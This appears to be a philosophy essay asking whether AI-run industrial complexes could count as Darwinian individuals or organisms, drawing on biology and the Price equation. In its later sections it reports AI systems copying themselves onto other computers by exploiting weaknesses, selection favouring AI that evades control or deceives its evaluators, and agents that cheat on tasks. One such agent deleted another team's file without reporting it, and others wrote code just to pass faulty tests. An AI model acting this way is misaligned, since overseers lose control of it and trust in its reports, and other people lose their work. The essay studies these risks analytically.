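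The same reasoning extends easily to industrial complexes. Two halls on one site are parts of one complex. Two campuses that share a power line are plausibly parts of one complex too, as are two that share only a data cable and a plan. If dandelions count as one individual because they are identical copies, then a complex on another continent that runs the same weights is part of the first complex.

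Godfrey-Smith's main objection to Janzen's rule is that it fails badly for bacteria. A bacterium that divides without mutating much produces a genetic copy of itself, so under the rule it has only grown. If two strains are put in a dish with a toxin that only one can tolerate, only the tolerant strain increases. This is clearly natural selection, but under the rule there is no reproduction for selection to act on. The same problem arises with viruses. Since bacteria and viruses clearly evolve, reproduction in the evolutionary sense can't require genetic novelty.

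He also argues that the genetic identity in Janzen's examples is an idealization. Human cells pick up nearly two single-letter mutations per division by Godfrey-Smith's estimate, so two cells each 40 divisions from a common ancestor would differ in about 144 places. The branches of an old oak may have been diverging genetically for centuries.

This second answer carries over poorly to AI, because software can check that two sets of weights match bit for bit, so the copies can be identical. But the answer about bacteria doesn't depend on copying errors. Two things can be exactly alike and still be distinct, and Godfrey-Smith holds that reproduction means producing another thing, whether or not it is of a new type. Founding complexes with identical weights might still form one individual if they all acted under one plan, but the reason would be the shared plan. Identical weights would be neither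 necessary nor sufficient.

### Do parents have to pass on material?

A founding complex could in principle send only design files and no equipment. Some theorists would say this is not reproduction. Griesemer (2000), in *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance*, requires "material overlap", meaning that some parts of the offspring were once parts of the parent. He compares a photocopy of a painting with half of the torn canvas. Both resemble the original, but only the torn half contains any of it, so the photocopy is a case of copying. For reproduction, the transferred parts must also give the offspring the capacity to develop, which for Griesemer means at least acquiring the ability to reproduce.

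His practical reason is that a blueprint depends heavily on its receiver, which must already be able to act on it. A photocopier is far more complicated than the page it copies, and it also needs repairers, spare parts and a supply network. An egg carries much of the necessary machinery and some food, so it can work in a wider range of conditions.

This captures the difference between sending files and sending a starter plant. Files sent to an empty field produce nothing. A construction company may use them to build a data center, but most of the machinery it uses is its own.

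Godfrey-Smith's counterexample is retroviruses, such as HIV. A retrovirus causes a cell to copy the viral genes into the cell's DNA. The cell later makes new viral genes and protein coats from its own supplies, so a new virus need not contain any matter from the old one. Retroviruses still have parents and offspring, pass on small variations, and evolve quickly enough to cause serious medical problems. Godfrey-Smith concludes that nothing in the logic of Darwinism requires material overlap between parent and offspring, though most living things have it.

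According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Griesemer thinks Godfrey-Smith read too much into the requirement, and that his own main concern was that parents should cause their offspring. Griesemer has also proposed a different way of tracing the material, which *Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?* (Babcock 2019) explains with food. When an animal eats, it takes over the food's material and builds it into its own body, so the material no longer belongs to the food. Similarly, a virus could be said to take over the cell's material when it directs the assembly of new viruses.

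Babcock applies this to yeast chromosomes that researchers build from a recorded sequence, often with chemical building blocks from a manufacturer. He concludes that the synthetic chromosomes belong to the yeast's line of descent because the recorded information connects them to it. The laboratory machines that assemble them are outside that line, since they make yeast chromosomes and not more laboratory machines. A contractor that built complexes from files would likewise do most of the work of reproducing them without being one of their ancestors.

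An even closer parallel appears in Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book with his replies. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a couple, Herb and Alice, who have their genomes sequenced. A computer combines the two sequences as sex would have done, a laboratory builds the resulting DNA, and someone places it in a human egg. The data might even travel by satellite. Godfrey-Smith accepts that the child, Hal, is the offspring of Herb and Alice. When the biologist Craig Venter announced a bacterium with a laboratory-made genome soon afterward, Godfrey-Smith called it a "little Hal", but added that it had a formal parent and a material parent.

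That seems the right way to describe a complex that a contractor builds from another complex's files. The old complex is its formal parent, and the contractor supplies the rest. The retrovirus case is strong enough to treat material overlap as optional when deciding whether complexes are Darwinian individuals. A files-only complex can reproduce, but only as a scaffolded reproducer, and it stops reproducing if contractors stop taking its orders. Griesemer's requirement of material overlap is still useful because it prompts us to check what machinery already exists where the files are sent. The founding complex meets the requirement anyway, because its package includes some equipment.

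### Copied weights and rebuilt plants

Copies of the model are easy to mistake for new complexes. An operator might load the same weights onto ten thousand more machines in an afternoon. In a sense the weights would have reproduced ten thousand times, but there would still be one complex, with the same halls, turbines and factories.

Living things have the same two levels. Human DNA contains "jumping genes", some of which can cause the cell to insert extra copies of them elsewhere in the genome. A person can carry many copies and have no children. Conversely, the founding complex could produce a new complex while copying its weights only once. It is legitimate to count either copies of the weights or new complexes, but an investigator studying complexes has to count the latter.

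The other mistake is to count replacements as offspring. Suppose a fire destroys a chip factory, and the complex rebuilds it from the stored designs. The new factory is a replacement because the complex has no more factories than it had before the fire. It can look like offspring because it went through a bottleneck, growing from a small set of files, and closely resembles the old factory.

*Individuals* discusses metamorphosis, the biological version of this. When a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, many of its cells die and much of the body forms anew. But a caterpillar can produce only one butterfly, which is a reason not to call the butterfly its offspring. Without multiplication, some members of a population can do better than others only if the others disappear, so the population has to keep shrinking. *Complex Life Cycles and the Evolutionary Process* (2022) therefore separates reproduction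 from growth, and sorts life cycles by where multiplication, bottlenecks and sex occur.

Reproduction depends on whether a parent could have more than one offspring, regardless of how many it has had. A complex that has founded one other and could found another next year is reproducing. A complex that had to dismantle its only chip factory to fill the package, and shut down once the package left, would only have moved.

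## Testing for natural selection among complexes

A founding complex that made perfect copies of itself would reproduce, but there would be no differences among the copies for natural selection to act on. Lewontin's conditions also require that complexes differ, that offspring inherit these differences, and that some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring a complex leaves. An industrial complex also contains smaller things that multiply, such as AI models and chip designs. Each needs its own test, because one can evolve without the others.

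### Four candidate units

*AI models* pass this test most easily. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) briefly argues that developers can copy models, the models can vary, and people are more likely to reuse the variants that perform well. This selection acts on variants rather than on running copies. Ten thousand copies of the same weights contain no variation, so which of them run longest doesn't affect later models.

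*Chip designs* probably pass too, although a single chip has no offspring. Engineers reuse parts of old designs in new ones, and designs that sell well are more likely to have successors.

*Plants* are a mixed case. Chip factories differ, and a company might use its best one as the pattern for the next two, which would be scaffolded heredity. But if engineers combine ideas from six factories and a textbook, the new factory has no definite parents. In the trading complex, it would also be easy to mistake the spread of an AI system for the spread of a plant, for example if owners hired the AI system that runs the most profitable plant to run four more.

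The *whole complex* fails the test in most versions. Today's supply chain has no separate offspring, and neither does a single-plan complex, however large it grows. The founding complex can pass once it has founded others. By definition, its peculiarities carry over to the complexes it founds, but they may not affect how well those complexes found others. An odd layout of cooling pipes, for example, could persist for ten generations with no such effect.

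| Unit | Is there a population? | Do differences carry over? | Do they affect the number of successors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly through people's choices |
| Chip designs | Yes | Yes, through reused parts | Yes, through sales |
| Plants | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Single-plan complex | No, only one | No offspring | No offspring |
| Founding complex | Yes, after the first founding | Yes, by definition | The definition leaves this open |

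A population of complexes would also be small, at least at first. With only five of them, a flood or a canceled power contract could easily matter more than any inherited trait.

Heredity may be less reliable in AI than in living things. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, points out that mutations to DNA are small and random, whereas an AI that designs its own successor might produce something with little in common with itself. In Harris's model, a program's fitness is the amount of computing that people give to its descendants. Average fitness need not rise and can fall to zero, but it climbs to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. Likewise, if a founding complex redesigned everything before sending out each package, its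 offspring would inherit very little from it.

### De-Darwinized parts

Selection among the parts of a complex can harm the whole. Suppose agents (copies of an AI model that carry out tasks) compete for computing time, and the complex makes more copies of the agents that finish the most work. An agent that exaggerates the urgency of its jobs will get more computing time, finish more work and spread, even as other jobs fall behind. Tumor cells spread in the same way and harm the body.

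De-Darwinization curbs natural selection among the parts of a larger unit. A bottleneck removes most of the variation among the parts. A germ/soma divide limits what a part can gain, because even a very successful skin cell passes nothing on to the next generation. The most drastic method is to stop the parts from reproducing on their own. According to *Evolutionary Connectionism*, changes that prevent independent reproduction suppress fitness differences among the parts and may allow natural selection to act on the larger unit.

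An industrial complex could use all of these methods, probably more easily than a body can. It could run identical weights everywhere, erase each agent's learning when a job ends, and allow only one office to make copies. The single-plan complex is already close to this, but the trading complex isn't, because its owners can replace AI systems that lose money with copies of systems that make money.

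That does not mean selection now acts on the single-plan complex as a whole. Prieto explains that Clarke separates *policing* mechanisms, which limit selection inside an object, from *demarcation* mechanisms, which increase its capacity to take part in selection against other objects. A bottleneck is a policing mechanism, while sex is a demarcation mechanism because it makes whole organisms differ from one another. A single-plan complex could have excellent policing but no demarcation, and there would then be little selection either within it or among complexes.

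### The Price equation at two levels

The Price equation can show how much selection there is at each level. In its basic form, which Harris derives, it splits the change in a trait's average value into two parts. One comes from selection, and the other from differences between parents and their offspring. If every copy is exact, only the selection part remains, and the two-level version splits that part again:

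$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W_k, Z_k)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Cov}_k(w_{ik}, z_{ik})]}{\bar{w}}$$

Take shared upkeep as the trait, meaning work such as testing backups that benefits every agent in the complex. The symbols then have these meanings:

- $i$ labels an agent, and $k$ labels the complex it belongs to.
- $z_{ik}$ is 1 if the agent does upkeep and 0 if it doesn't.
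- $w_{ik}$ is the number of copies that the agent leaves in the next generation.
- $Z_k$ and $W_k$ are the averages of $z_{ik}$ and $w_{ik}$ within complex $k$. So $Z_k$ is the share of its agents that do upkeep.
- $\bar{z}$ and $\bar{w}$ are the averages over all agents in all complexes, and $\Delta \bar{z}$ is the change in $\bar{z}$ over one generation.
- $\mathrm{Cov}(W_k, Z_k)$ is the covariance across complexes. It is positive if agents leave more copies, on average, in complexes where more of them do upkeep.
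- $\mathrm{Cov}_k(w_{ik}, z_{ik})$ is the covariance among the agents inside complex $k$. It is negative if agents that do upkeep leave fewer copies than their neighbors.
- $\mathrm{E}$ means the average over the complexes.

This form assumes that each generation replaces the last and, for simple averages, that the complexes start at equal size.

Suppose two complexes are of equal size. In the first, 80 percent of agents do upkeep, and agents leave an average of 3 copies each. In the second, 20 percent do upkeep, and agents leave an average of 1 copy each. Across both complexes, 50 percent of agents do upkeep, and the average number of copies is 2.

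The between-complex term is the covariance between number of copies and share of upkeep, divided by $\bar{w}$. To find the covariance, we multiply each complex's deviation from the average number of copies by its deviation from the average share of upkeep, then average the products. The product is (3 − 2) × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.30 for the first complex and (1 − 2) × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.30 for the second, so the covariance is 0.30. Dividing by $\bar{w}$ gives 0.30/2 = 0.15.

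Upkeep takes time, so assume that agents doing it leave fewer copies than others in the same complex, and that the average within-complex covariance is −0.10. Dividing by 2 gives −0.05. The total change is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, so the share of agents doing upkeep rises from 50 to 60 percent.

A head count gives the same answer. Let each complex start with 100 agents and have a within-complex covariance of exactly −0.10:

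| | Agents before | Average copies each | Agents after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complex, upkeep | 80 | 2.875 | 230 |
| First complex, no upkeep | 20 | 3.5 | 70 |
| Second complex, upkeep | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Second complex, no upkeep | 80 | 1.125 | 90 |

Afterward, 240 of the 400 agents do upkeep. The share doing upkeep has fallen inside both complexes, from 80 to about 77 percent in the first and from 20 to 10 percent in the second. But it has risen overall because the first complex now contains three-quarters of the agents.

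Clarke (2016), in *A levels-of-selection approach to evolutionary individuality*, proposes measuring individuality by dividing the between-group term by the sum of both terms, ignoring minus signs. The result runs from 0 (all selection is among the parts) to 1 (all selection is among the wholes). In this example it is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05), or 0.75. This figure applies only to upkeep, and other traits could give different ones, although Clarke expects good policing to make them similar. The method also requires measuring the fitness of all the parts in the same units. That works for copies of a model, but there is no obvious way to compare the fitness of an agent with that of a turbine. Clarke notes the same difficulty with partners from different species, and suggests measuring how closely their reproductive success is linked instead.

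Critics' more basic complaint is that the between-group term can be positive even when groups make no difference to how many copies an agent leaves. If we changed the example so that upkeep agents always left 3 copies and other agents always left 1, whichever complex they were in, the complexes would average 2.6 and 1.4 copies per agent. The between-complex term would be 0.09, even though moving an agent to the other complex wouldn't change its prospects. Biologists call this a cross-level by-product. Clarke's remedy is to look for a mechanism, such as policing, that would explain why selection acts on the groups. In our original example, the between-complex term can't be a by-product of upkeep agents copying themselves faster, since they copy themselves more slowly than their neighbors. However, the first complex might do better only because its electricity is cheaper.

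Even with a good mechanism, this calculation would not show that complexes reproduce. The example starts and ends with two complexes. The quantity $W_k$ counts copies of agents, so the first complex could score 3 just by filling its empty halls with servers. In 1988 the biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished this kind of multilevel selection from a second kind, in which a group's fitness is the number of new groups it produces. To test for the second kind, an investigator would have to redefine $W_k$ as the number of daughter complexes and check that the daughters resemble their parents. Both complexes in the example would then score 0. A pair of single-plan complexes could therefore get 0.75 on Clarke's measure even if neither had ever produced offspring.

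### Evolvable AI

The evidence that AI already evolves comes from models and agents, not from whole complexes. In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *PNAS* on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They argue in the abstract that such systems may soon emerge, and they distinguish two scenarios. In the *breeder* scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In the *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

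Tierra, for example, is a digital ecosystem in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that parasites evolved in it, and then parasites of those parasites. People keep Tierra in a sealed environment, so it is open only in the sense that nobody chooses which programs win.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry do not think breeding is safe either. Farmers have mostly selected animals for traits that don't affect people's ability to control them, such as the taste of their milk, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* also reports their warning that unless control over reproduction is perfect, it will select most strongly for whatever can evade it, much as antibiotics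 select for resistant bacteria. They want that control to be centralized and complete.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that AI reproducing in the wild would be dangerous, but thinks those who warn about it have overstated how close it is. One example they give of a step toward an ecosystem is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Boudry replies that the agents succeed or fail on coding tests that people chose, so this is still breeding. He says the same about AI models that anyone can download and modify. He compares their thousands of users, who have different tastes, to the farmers who bred medieval crops without a central plan. Boudry also doubts that intelligence brings a drive to escape, since chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control.

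In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behavior, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which the systems copied themselves to other computers by exploiting weaknesses in them. They concede that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities could allow an ecosystem to start. Given the stakes, they want regulation before there is proof.

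Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that people bred dogs by appearance and behavior for millennia without understanding their genes, and that precaution has its own downsides, as with nuclear power. Boudry adds that a language model's apparent deception doesn't serve the model's interests, because the model's future copying doesn't depend on whether the deception works.

That last claim is too strong as a general rule. In Harris's model people control all the computing, which makes it a breeder scenario, but deception still spreads if fooling human evaluators gets a program's descendants more resources. Harris suggests allocating those resources by objective tests instead. The model shows that human control of reproduction isn't enough to rule out selection for deception, though it doesn't show that any current AI deceives people for this reason.

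On the narrower question of individuality, the two sides disagree less than it may seem. Boudry grants that breeding and wild evolution both meet Lewontin's minimal conditions. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, argue that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. A wheat plant is still a Darwinian individual although farmers choose the seed. Likewise, complexes could still be Darwinian individuals if a human board decided which founding complexes could send out packages and favored those with certain inherited traits. Human control matters a great deal for safety, but it has much less bearing on whether complexes are Darwinian individuals.

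Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into something measurable. They propose checking an AI system for five properties:

1. It can replicate or start new instances of itself.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in a form that later versions can inherit.
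3. It has ways to vary, such as rewriting or retraining itself.
4. Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success at evading controls.
5. It can reach outside resources, such as cloud computers or robots.

The first four are close to Lewontin's conditions, and the fifth concerns what an evolving system could acquire. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records showing which version came from which, and to prohibit AI systems from acquiring cloud computing on their own. Their thresholds combine bans like this one with required safeguards, such as shutdown tests and independent logs of risky actions, but none sets a maximum amount of variation or inheritance. Lineage records would still be very useful for testing a complex. If a founding complex logged every package, with each design change and the number of later foundings, an investigator could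 use measured values in the Price equation.

### Selection without reproduction

Some theorists think this approach is too demanding, because natural selection doesn't require reproduction. If they are right, the single-plan complex might be subject to natural selection, since it maintains itself even though it has no offspring.

*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, Kulish and colleagues, 2026) replaces heredity, a relation between parents and offspring, with "memory". A population has memory if its mix of types stays fairly stable over time, for whatever reason. Reproduction can keep the mix stable, but a lasting change to the environment could too.

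They tested the idea with computer simulations of two types of unit, A and B. The units don't reproduce. Their surroundings produce them at random, at a certain rate for each type. When a unit appears, it can alter its surroundings so that they produce more units of its type. At regular intervals an "extinction" removes every A and every B, leaving only the altered surroundings, so no later unit has an earlier one as its parent.

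In the first simulations, the surroundings initially produced B at twice the rate of A. When resources were unlimited and only A could alter its surroundings, A made up 83 percent of the population after two extinctions. When B could also alter its surroundings, but half as well, B led at first and A overtook it later.

In the next simulations, each B lasted 20 time steps and each A only 10. B dominated when neither type altered its surroundings, and A dominated when only A did. When both types altered their surroundings and A was twice as good at it, they ended up about equally common. When A was four times as good, it dominated before the first extinction.

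The last simulation used a grid of 100 small environments, only one of which produced any A at the start. At each extinction, every unit had a 1 percent chance of moving to a neighboring environment instead of disappearing. A was more common than B across the grid after 20 extinctions and had almost completely replaced it after 35.

These results show that the idea is coherent, but not that the process is common in nature, because the programmers built in the rule that past units make similar ones more likely. The simulations also never introduce new types, and Papale and colleagues accept that a population must be regenerated before this process can explain new traits. A skeptic could say that in the last simulation the environments rich in A were what multiplied. Papale and colleagues themselves suggest that such environments may have been forerunners of things that reproduce.

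*From episodes to populations* describes a related process based on lifespan alone. Patterns that last longer become more common, so they take part in more of the interactions that form new patterns. Persistence then has the role that fitness has in the Price equation.

Papale and colleagues name corporations as possible cases, and an industrial case is easy to imagine. A chip factory that closes may leave behind trained workers, a strong grid connection and suppliers who stock its parts. The next factory on the site is then more likely to be of the same type, even if its builders never look at the old one's plans.

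Even on this view, selection couldn't act on a single-plan complex if only one existed, because there would be no population in which it could become more common. But suppose that different owners independently built twenty single-plan complexes. Some designs might last longer, or might reshape suppliers and regulations in ways that made similar complexes easier to build. Those designs would become more common, and on this view that would be natural selection among complexes, although none of them had a parent. If nobody built any more, selection could only thin out the original twenty. The complexes still wouldn't be Darwinian individuals in the usual sense, which requires reproduction, but selection could act on them.

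The view might also apply inside a single complex. Each time the operator replaced all the chips, the old cooling pipes and power connections would favor new chips of a similar kind. Types of chip could then evolve in this broader sense, without any chip having offspring.

### Units of selection that are not individuals

The philosopher David Hull argued in the 1970s and 1980s that anything natural selection acts on must be an individual. Prieto calls this the Individuality Assumption. To test it, Prieto defines an individual by three properties that come in degrees. Unity means that the parts hold together within some boundary. Identity means that the thing is distinct from others and remains the same thing over time. Autonomy means that it exists in its own right and not merely as part of something else.

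Prieto then examines eleven concepts of what takes part in selection and finds that most require little of any of these. One reason is that different things can play different roles in selection. A *replicator* is something whose structure gets copied, such as a gene. It needs a definite structure that lasts, so it scores high on identity, but it can be a passive fragment of something larger. An *interactor* is something that meets its environment and succeeds or fails there as a unit. It needs only enough unity for its parts to affect each other's fitness, and it can be short-lived or have changing members.

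In an industrial complex, the model weights are a good candidate for the replicator, while a plant or the whole complex could be the interactor. If a well-run complex prospers and its owners copy the weights elsewhere, selection has acted through the complex without producing more complexes. It may also be hard to tell which unit has benefited from an adaptation. Prieto's example is the honeybee's sting, which usually kills the bee that uses it. Some biologists explain the sting by its benefit to the bee's relatives, who carry the same genes, and others by its benefit to the colony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* separates four questions that biologists have often treated as one when asking about "the" unit of selection, and reports that the answers are still in dispute.

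Prieto acknowledges that his argument depends partly on the chosen definition of an individual, and a less demanding definition would count more things as individuals. But his argument fits well with how Godfrey-Smith uses "Darwinian individual". To count reproduction, Godfrey-Smith asks only that we can tell who came from whom and roughly where one thing ends and another begins. A gene can meet that standard, and so could a founding complex, even if quite loosely organized.

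Only one of Prieto's eleven concepts, which comes from Okasha, demands a high degree of all three properties. It applies to something whose evolved traits all contribute to a single overall goal, which requires that its parts not work against each other. Counting daughter complexes can't establish this, because a founding complex might have hundreds of descendants while its own power plants and data centers still compete for the same gas.

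## Measuring cooperation and conflict among the parts

In *Beyond society* (2009), the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann propose that the defining trait of an organism is near-unanimous cooperation among its parts. In *Problems of multi-species organisms* (2016), they describe this as high cooperation and very low conflict, so that the whole has adaptations and the adaptations of its parts do little to disrupt it. They call this property organismality.

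A Darwinian individual is something natural selection can act on, whereas organismality describes what selection has produced. An investigator can therefore look for organismality in a single-plan complex, even though it has never reproduced, by observing how its industrial plants cooperate or conflict.

Parts can affect each other a lot without forming an organism. The malaria parasite and its host interact in many ways, but mostly by thwarting each other. "Very low" conflict doesn't mean none, though. Many plants have mutant mitochondria that make them male-sterile, which can benefit the mitochondria because they usually pass only through the female line, but these plants are still organisms.

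### The chart

Queller and Strassmann plot cooperation on one axis and conflict on the other. Strassmann explains in a Rice University news release, *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), that the opposite of high cooperation is a lack of cooperation, not conflict. Partners can help each other a great deal and also fight a great deal, so the chart has four corners:

| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
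|---|---|---|
| **Much cooperation** | *Organisms*, such as a mouse or a honeybee colony | *Societies*, such as a human city |
| **Little cooperation** | *Simple groups*, such as a clone of aphids | *Competitors*, such as a lion and a gazelle |

The Portuguese man o'war is classed as an organism. It looks like one jellyfish about a foot long, but it consists of hundreds of smaller animals (Lenzen, 2019, *Tamed Conflict*). Each has a specialized job, and they hardly conflict.

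The honeybee colony is there too, although its members have competing interests in whose eggs become the males. Workers police each other's egg-laying, so little actual conflict results. Queller and Strassmann say in their lecture slides, *What is an organism?*, that the chart should record actual conflict. Potential conflict, which biologists estimate from factors such as relatedness and dependence, helps explain a group's position but doesn't determine it. So the identical weights of the AI agents in a complex would be a reason to expect little conflict among them, but someone would still have to check how much occurs.

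Running a city takes a great deal of cooperation, but a city is "far too full of conflicts" to be an organism, according to Queller and Strassmann. The people who keep it supplied with food and water also compete with each other for homes, jobs and customers. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set a stricter standard, which requires negligible conflict and members that can reproduce only as part of the group. They judge that human groups fail on both counts. They explain that natural selection favors whatever is best for each member's own genes, including copies in its relatives, and that this matches what is best for the group only if there is no conflict within it.

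*Human societal development* reports that, since the mid-1990s, several scientists have suggested that people are becoming parts of a new, higher-level individual, partly because human societies function in many ways like organisms or insect colonies. But that similarity is mostly evidence of cooperation, which Queller and Strassmann already grant. To classify a city as an organism in their scheme, one would also have to show that conflict within it had become very low.

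### What an organism can do without

If only cooperation and conflict matter, many familiar features of organisms are optional. The table below shows the ones listed in *Beyond society*. Nearly all the examples of organisms that lack these features come from the lecture slides, and the last column applies the list to industry.

| Inessential trait | A living exception | What a complex could do |
|---|---|---|
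| Physical contact | Honeybee colony, whose foragers fly off alone | Have campuses on several continents |
| Indivisibility | Honeybee colony, which can split in two | Carry on after losing a campus |
| Close relatedness | A male anglerfish fused to his mate | Use unrelated AI models |
| Growth from a single cell | Slime mold | Form by joining existing plants |
| Co-transmission (passing partners on together) | Lichen | Find new partners for each new plant |
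| Germ/soma divide | Redwood | Let any campus found a new complex |
| Shared species | An animal cell and its mitochondria | Combine power plants with chip factories |

The single-plan complex scored 0 for both its bottleneck and its germ/soma divide. Neither score counts against it here.

A drawback of a liberal definition like this is that experts can disagree about where a partnership belongs. Queller and Strassmann give the bobtail squid and its glowing bacteria as an example of close cooperation without conflict. West and colleagues say the pair has enough conflict for cheating bacteria to evolve, and note that the squid expels bacteria that don't glow. The chart can't resolve this disagreement because its axes have no units.

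### Slaves, dupes and designed parts

Some partnerships run smoothly even though one side gets nothing out of them. Certain ants capture the pupae of another species, which grow up to work in their captors' colony. The colony functions quite harmoniously, apart from occasional rebellions. A bird with a cuckoo chick in its nest will exhaust itself feeding the chick.

Queller and Strassmann think no one would call either of these pairs an organism, so they amend their definition. Each party "must have evolved to benefit its partners" and to do them extremely little harm. The helpful habits of the captive ants and the bird evolved for other reasons, and their species tend to evolve ways to escape. Without the amendment, a small fish that swims toward an anglerfish's lure might count as cooperating with the anglerfish.

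It is unclear whether designed, trained or purchased parts can ever meet this condition. One could argue that they can't, because a turbine hasn't evolved to benefit anything. Its manufacturer designed it for any customer who needs electricity. An AI model might be even more like a captive ant, if developers trained it to be helpful to people and the complex then used that helpfulness to run pumps. If design did count as evolution, a refrigerator would seem to qualify as an organism, since engineers shaped its parts to work together and those parts have no conflicts.

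The counterargument is that the amendment is meant to separate parts shaped to help from parts that are merely exploited, and engineers can shape a part to help just as natural selection can. Suppose they train a control model on the complex's own records and keep only the versions that run its plants well. The resulting model helps the plants because of what earlier versions did for them. Repurposed parts aren't necessarily disqualified either. Queller and Strassmann say the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced every part over the decades, could still function as a ship with a sail made from a tent and a rudder from a plow. The refrigerator isn't an organism anyway, because its parts work together to keep food cold, not to keep the refrigerator going.

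I find no good reason to insist on natural selection here, but that doesn't let every part in.

A useful check is how a part changes over time. Captive ants and cuckoo hosts tend to evolve ways to escape the partnership. If the complex's engineers choose each new version of a chip because it suits the complex better, the chip's design has been shaped to benefit the complex. But if the supplier redesigns the chip for a bigger customer, any benefit to the complex is a by-product.

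The amendment also requires the complex to benefit its parts. It is hard to see what would benefit a turbine, but turbine designs and AI models have successors, and the complex can benefit them by ordering or making more. On this reading, a single-plan complex could meet the amendment, but a trading complex mostly wouldn't, because each owner would choose an AI system for what it does for that owner's plant.

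### Scoring a complex

An investigator could score a complex in five steps:

1. Choose the edge of the complex and a period, such as a month.
2. Estimate how much the complex could have produced in that period without any disputes.
3. For each part, record what it gave up to help the others and how much extra they produced as a result.
4. Record the output lost to disputes over power, chips and priority (whose job goes first).
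5. Divide the total benefit from step 3, and the total loss from step 4, by the figure from step 2. These are the cooperation and conflict scores.

Step 3 leaves out benefits that take the giver no extra effort or resources. A pollinator visits flowers for food and carries pollen only incidentally. A data center whose waste heat happens to warm the factory next door is likewise not cooperating in this sense. Acacia ants do put effort into defending their tree, and they get more food and nesting space when it thrives. Help that takes effort can still count if it eventually benefits the helper.

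Suppose a trading complex and a single-plan complex could each produce 1,000 units of output in a month, valued at the same fixed prices. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Trading complex | Single-plan complex |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant: gives up / others gain | 5 / 20 | 30 / 90 |
| Chip factory: gives up / others gain | 10 / 30 | 40 / 120 |
| Data center: gives up / others gain | 5 / 10 | 30 / 90 |
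| **Cooperation score** | 60/1,000 = 6% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| Lost to disputes over power | 50 | 5 |
| Lost to disputes over chips | 40 | 5 |
| Lost to disputes over priority | 30 | 10 |
| **Conflict score** | 120/1,000 = 12% | 20/1,000 = 2% |

In the single-plan complex, for example, the data center might pause its own jobs during a power shortage so that the chip factory doesn't lose a batch of half-finished wafers. The plan makes it do this, but a skin cell also serves the body without choosing to. In the trading complex, the AI system at the power plant might hold back electricity to get a better price, while the data center hoards chips that the power plant needs for its control room.

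The single-plan complex is clearly closer to the organism corner. The trading complex's position depends on whether paid deliveries count as cooperation. Step 3 excludes them when the price covers the seller's costs, which puts the trading complex near the competitors. But Queller and Strassmann rate the city as highly cooperative even though much of its cooperation is paid work. If paid deliveries counted, the trading complex would join the city among the societies. Either way, its conflict score of 12 percent would be too high for an organism.

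The hardest part would be deciding which losses count as losses from disputes. If a storm cuts the power supply, the lost output is due to scarcity, and only the extra loss from plants fighting over the remaining power is due to conflict. Meters, audits and lawyers use up resources even when they prevent disputes. It would be best to report those resources separately, since a complex that needs heavy policing to keep losses from disputes at 2 percent is different from one that does so without it.

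There is also no agreed cutoff for "high" or "very low". In *Contextual organismality*, Díaz‐Muñoz, Boddy and colleagues (2016) point out that biologists lack a common measure of cooperation and conflict, and fitness is the only currency all living things share. These scores measure output, not fitness, so we can use them to compare one complex with another but not with a beehive.

### Conflict among today's AI agents

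The low conflict score for the single-plan complex depends on the assumption that copies of an AI model rarely work against the plan. No one can test this on a real single-plan complex, but researchers have tested how often today's AI agents cheat on the tasks people give them.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) gives 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide, but not nearly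 wide enough to explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates. The choice of model could therefore matter a lot to a complex.

One of the scenarios closely resembles a dispute between parts. An agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Still, these rates aren't conflict scores, because they count runs rather than lost output, and one bad run at a power plant could do more damage than a thousand at a help desk. Most of the cheating is also against whoever set the task, not against another part of a complex. And a low rate isn't evidence of cooperation, since an agent that never helped anyone could score zero.

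Agents may also behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code just to pass the test.

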